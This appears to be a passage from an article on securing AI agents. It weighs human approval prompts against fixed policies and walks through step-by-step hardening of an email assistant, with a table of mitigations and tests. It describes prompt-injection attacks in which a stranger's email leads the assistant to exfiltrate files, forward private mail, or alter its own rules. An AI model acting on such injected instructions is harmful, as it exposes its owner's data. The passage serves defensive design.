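Wang and colleagues conclude from the popularity of human controls that people must stay involved in the decision. They argue that a user's request is rarely precise enough to settle every case, and that a better model can't supply information the user never gave. For example, whether an agent may delete old files can depend on plans that only the user knows. A guard model is also vulnerable to the kind of manipulation it is supposed to catch. The vendors' choices show that companies can build and sell these controls but not that the controls work, although Wang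 and colleagues see the choices as large-scale confirmation of their conclusion.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies mainly on software outside the model for security and treats people as a weak point. Users may approve a prompt they don't understand, and administrators may write a policy that allows too much. An auditor can read and test a fixed policy, and can tighten it without making anything else less safe.

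But someone has to write the policy. Software can't enforce terms such as "sensitive" because they have no fixed meaning, and nobody yet has a reliable way to turn ordinary language into exact rules. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a language model wrote the rules and missed nearly 30% of the necessary ones. So the second approach also depends on human judgement, but earlier, when someone decides what the agent may do.

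The evidence on approval prompts favours setting limits in advance. People are poor at catching one bad command among dozens, while a sandbox or an outbound limit applies equally to every command. An owner can reasonably require approval only for rare actions with serious consequences and let software enforce limits on the rest.

### One email assistant, one change at a time

Suppose an assistant can read its owner's whole mailbox, send mail to anyone, open any web address, and run shell commands on the owner's laptop, which the owner has set to "always allow." It has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so one email from a stranger could lead it to collect private files and upload them.

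Each row of the table changes only one setting. To simulate a fully misled model, the owner orders the forbidden action directly or runs the command from the place where the assistant runs its own commands. The tests don't use planted text, because a model that happened to ignore it would make an unprotected assistant look safe. All tests use dummy data.

| Change | Attack it stops | Function lost | How to test it |
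|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shell | An email that gets the assistant to run a program on the laptop | Converting attachments, running scripts | Ask for a command that creates an empty file, and check that no file appears |
| Keep the shell, but in a sandbox with one working folder | Theft of files and login keys stored elsewhere on the laptop | Working on other files unless the owner copies them in | Put a fake key outside the folder and try to read it from the sandbox |
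| Block all outbound traffic except to the mail and model services | Uploads to an attacker's server, or remote control of the laptop | Opening links and looking things up | Try to reach a server you own by web request and by name lookup, then check its logs |
| Have the mail service accept only approved recipients | Forwarding private mail to a stranger from the owner's account | Replying to new contacts without the owner's help | Order a message to a second address of your own that isn't on the list |
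| Move the mail password to a separate service that the shell can't read | Theft of the password for later use | Simple setup | Store a dummy password the same way and search for it from the shell |
| Make settings, instruction and memory files read-only for the assistant | An email that loosens the rules or affects later sessions | Learning preferences, installing tools | Order a harmless change, restart the assistant and check that nothing changed |
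| Delete the "always allow" rule | Commands that the owner recognises as dangerous | Unattended work | Run a command that used to pass and check for a prompt, then repeat with an odd but harmless one late in a long session |

Removing the shell limits the damage more than any other single change, because an attacker can use the shell both to read the owner's files and to send them out in several ways. An assistant that mainly answers mail loses little without a shell. But a stranger's email could still get the assistant to forward private messages, or to put their contents into a web address that it opens, so the owner also needs the limits on recipients and outbound traffic.

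With those three changes, the assistant can no longer send private mail directly to a stranger. It could still delete messages, give its owner a false summary or send a colleague something confidential. An attacker who had taken over an approved contact's account could also receive whatever the assistant sent there. The owner could add an approval prompt for deleting mail and for attaching files. These prompts should be rare enough for the owner to read each one.
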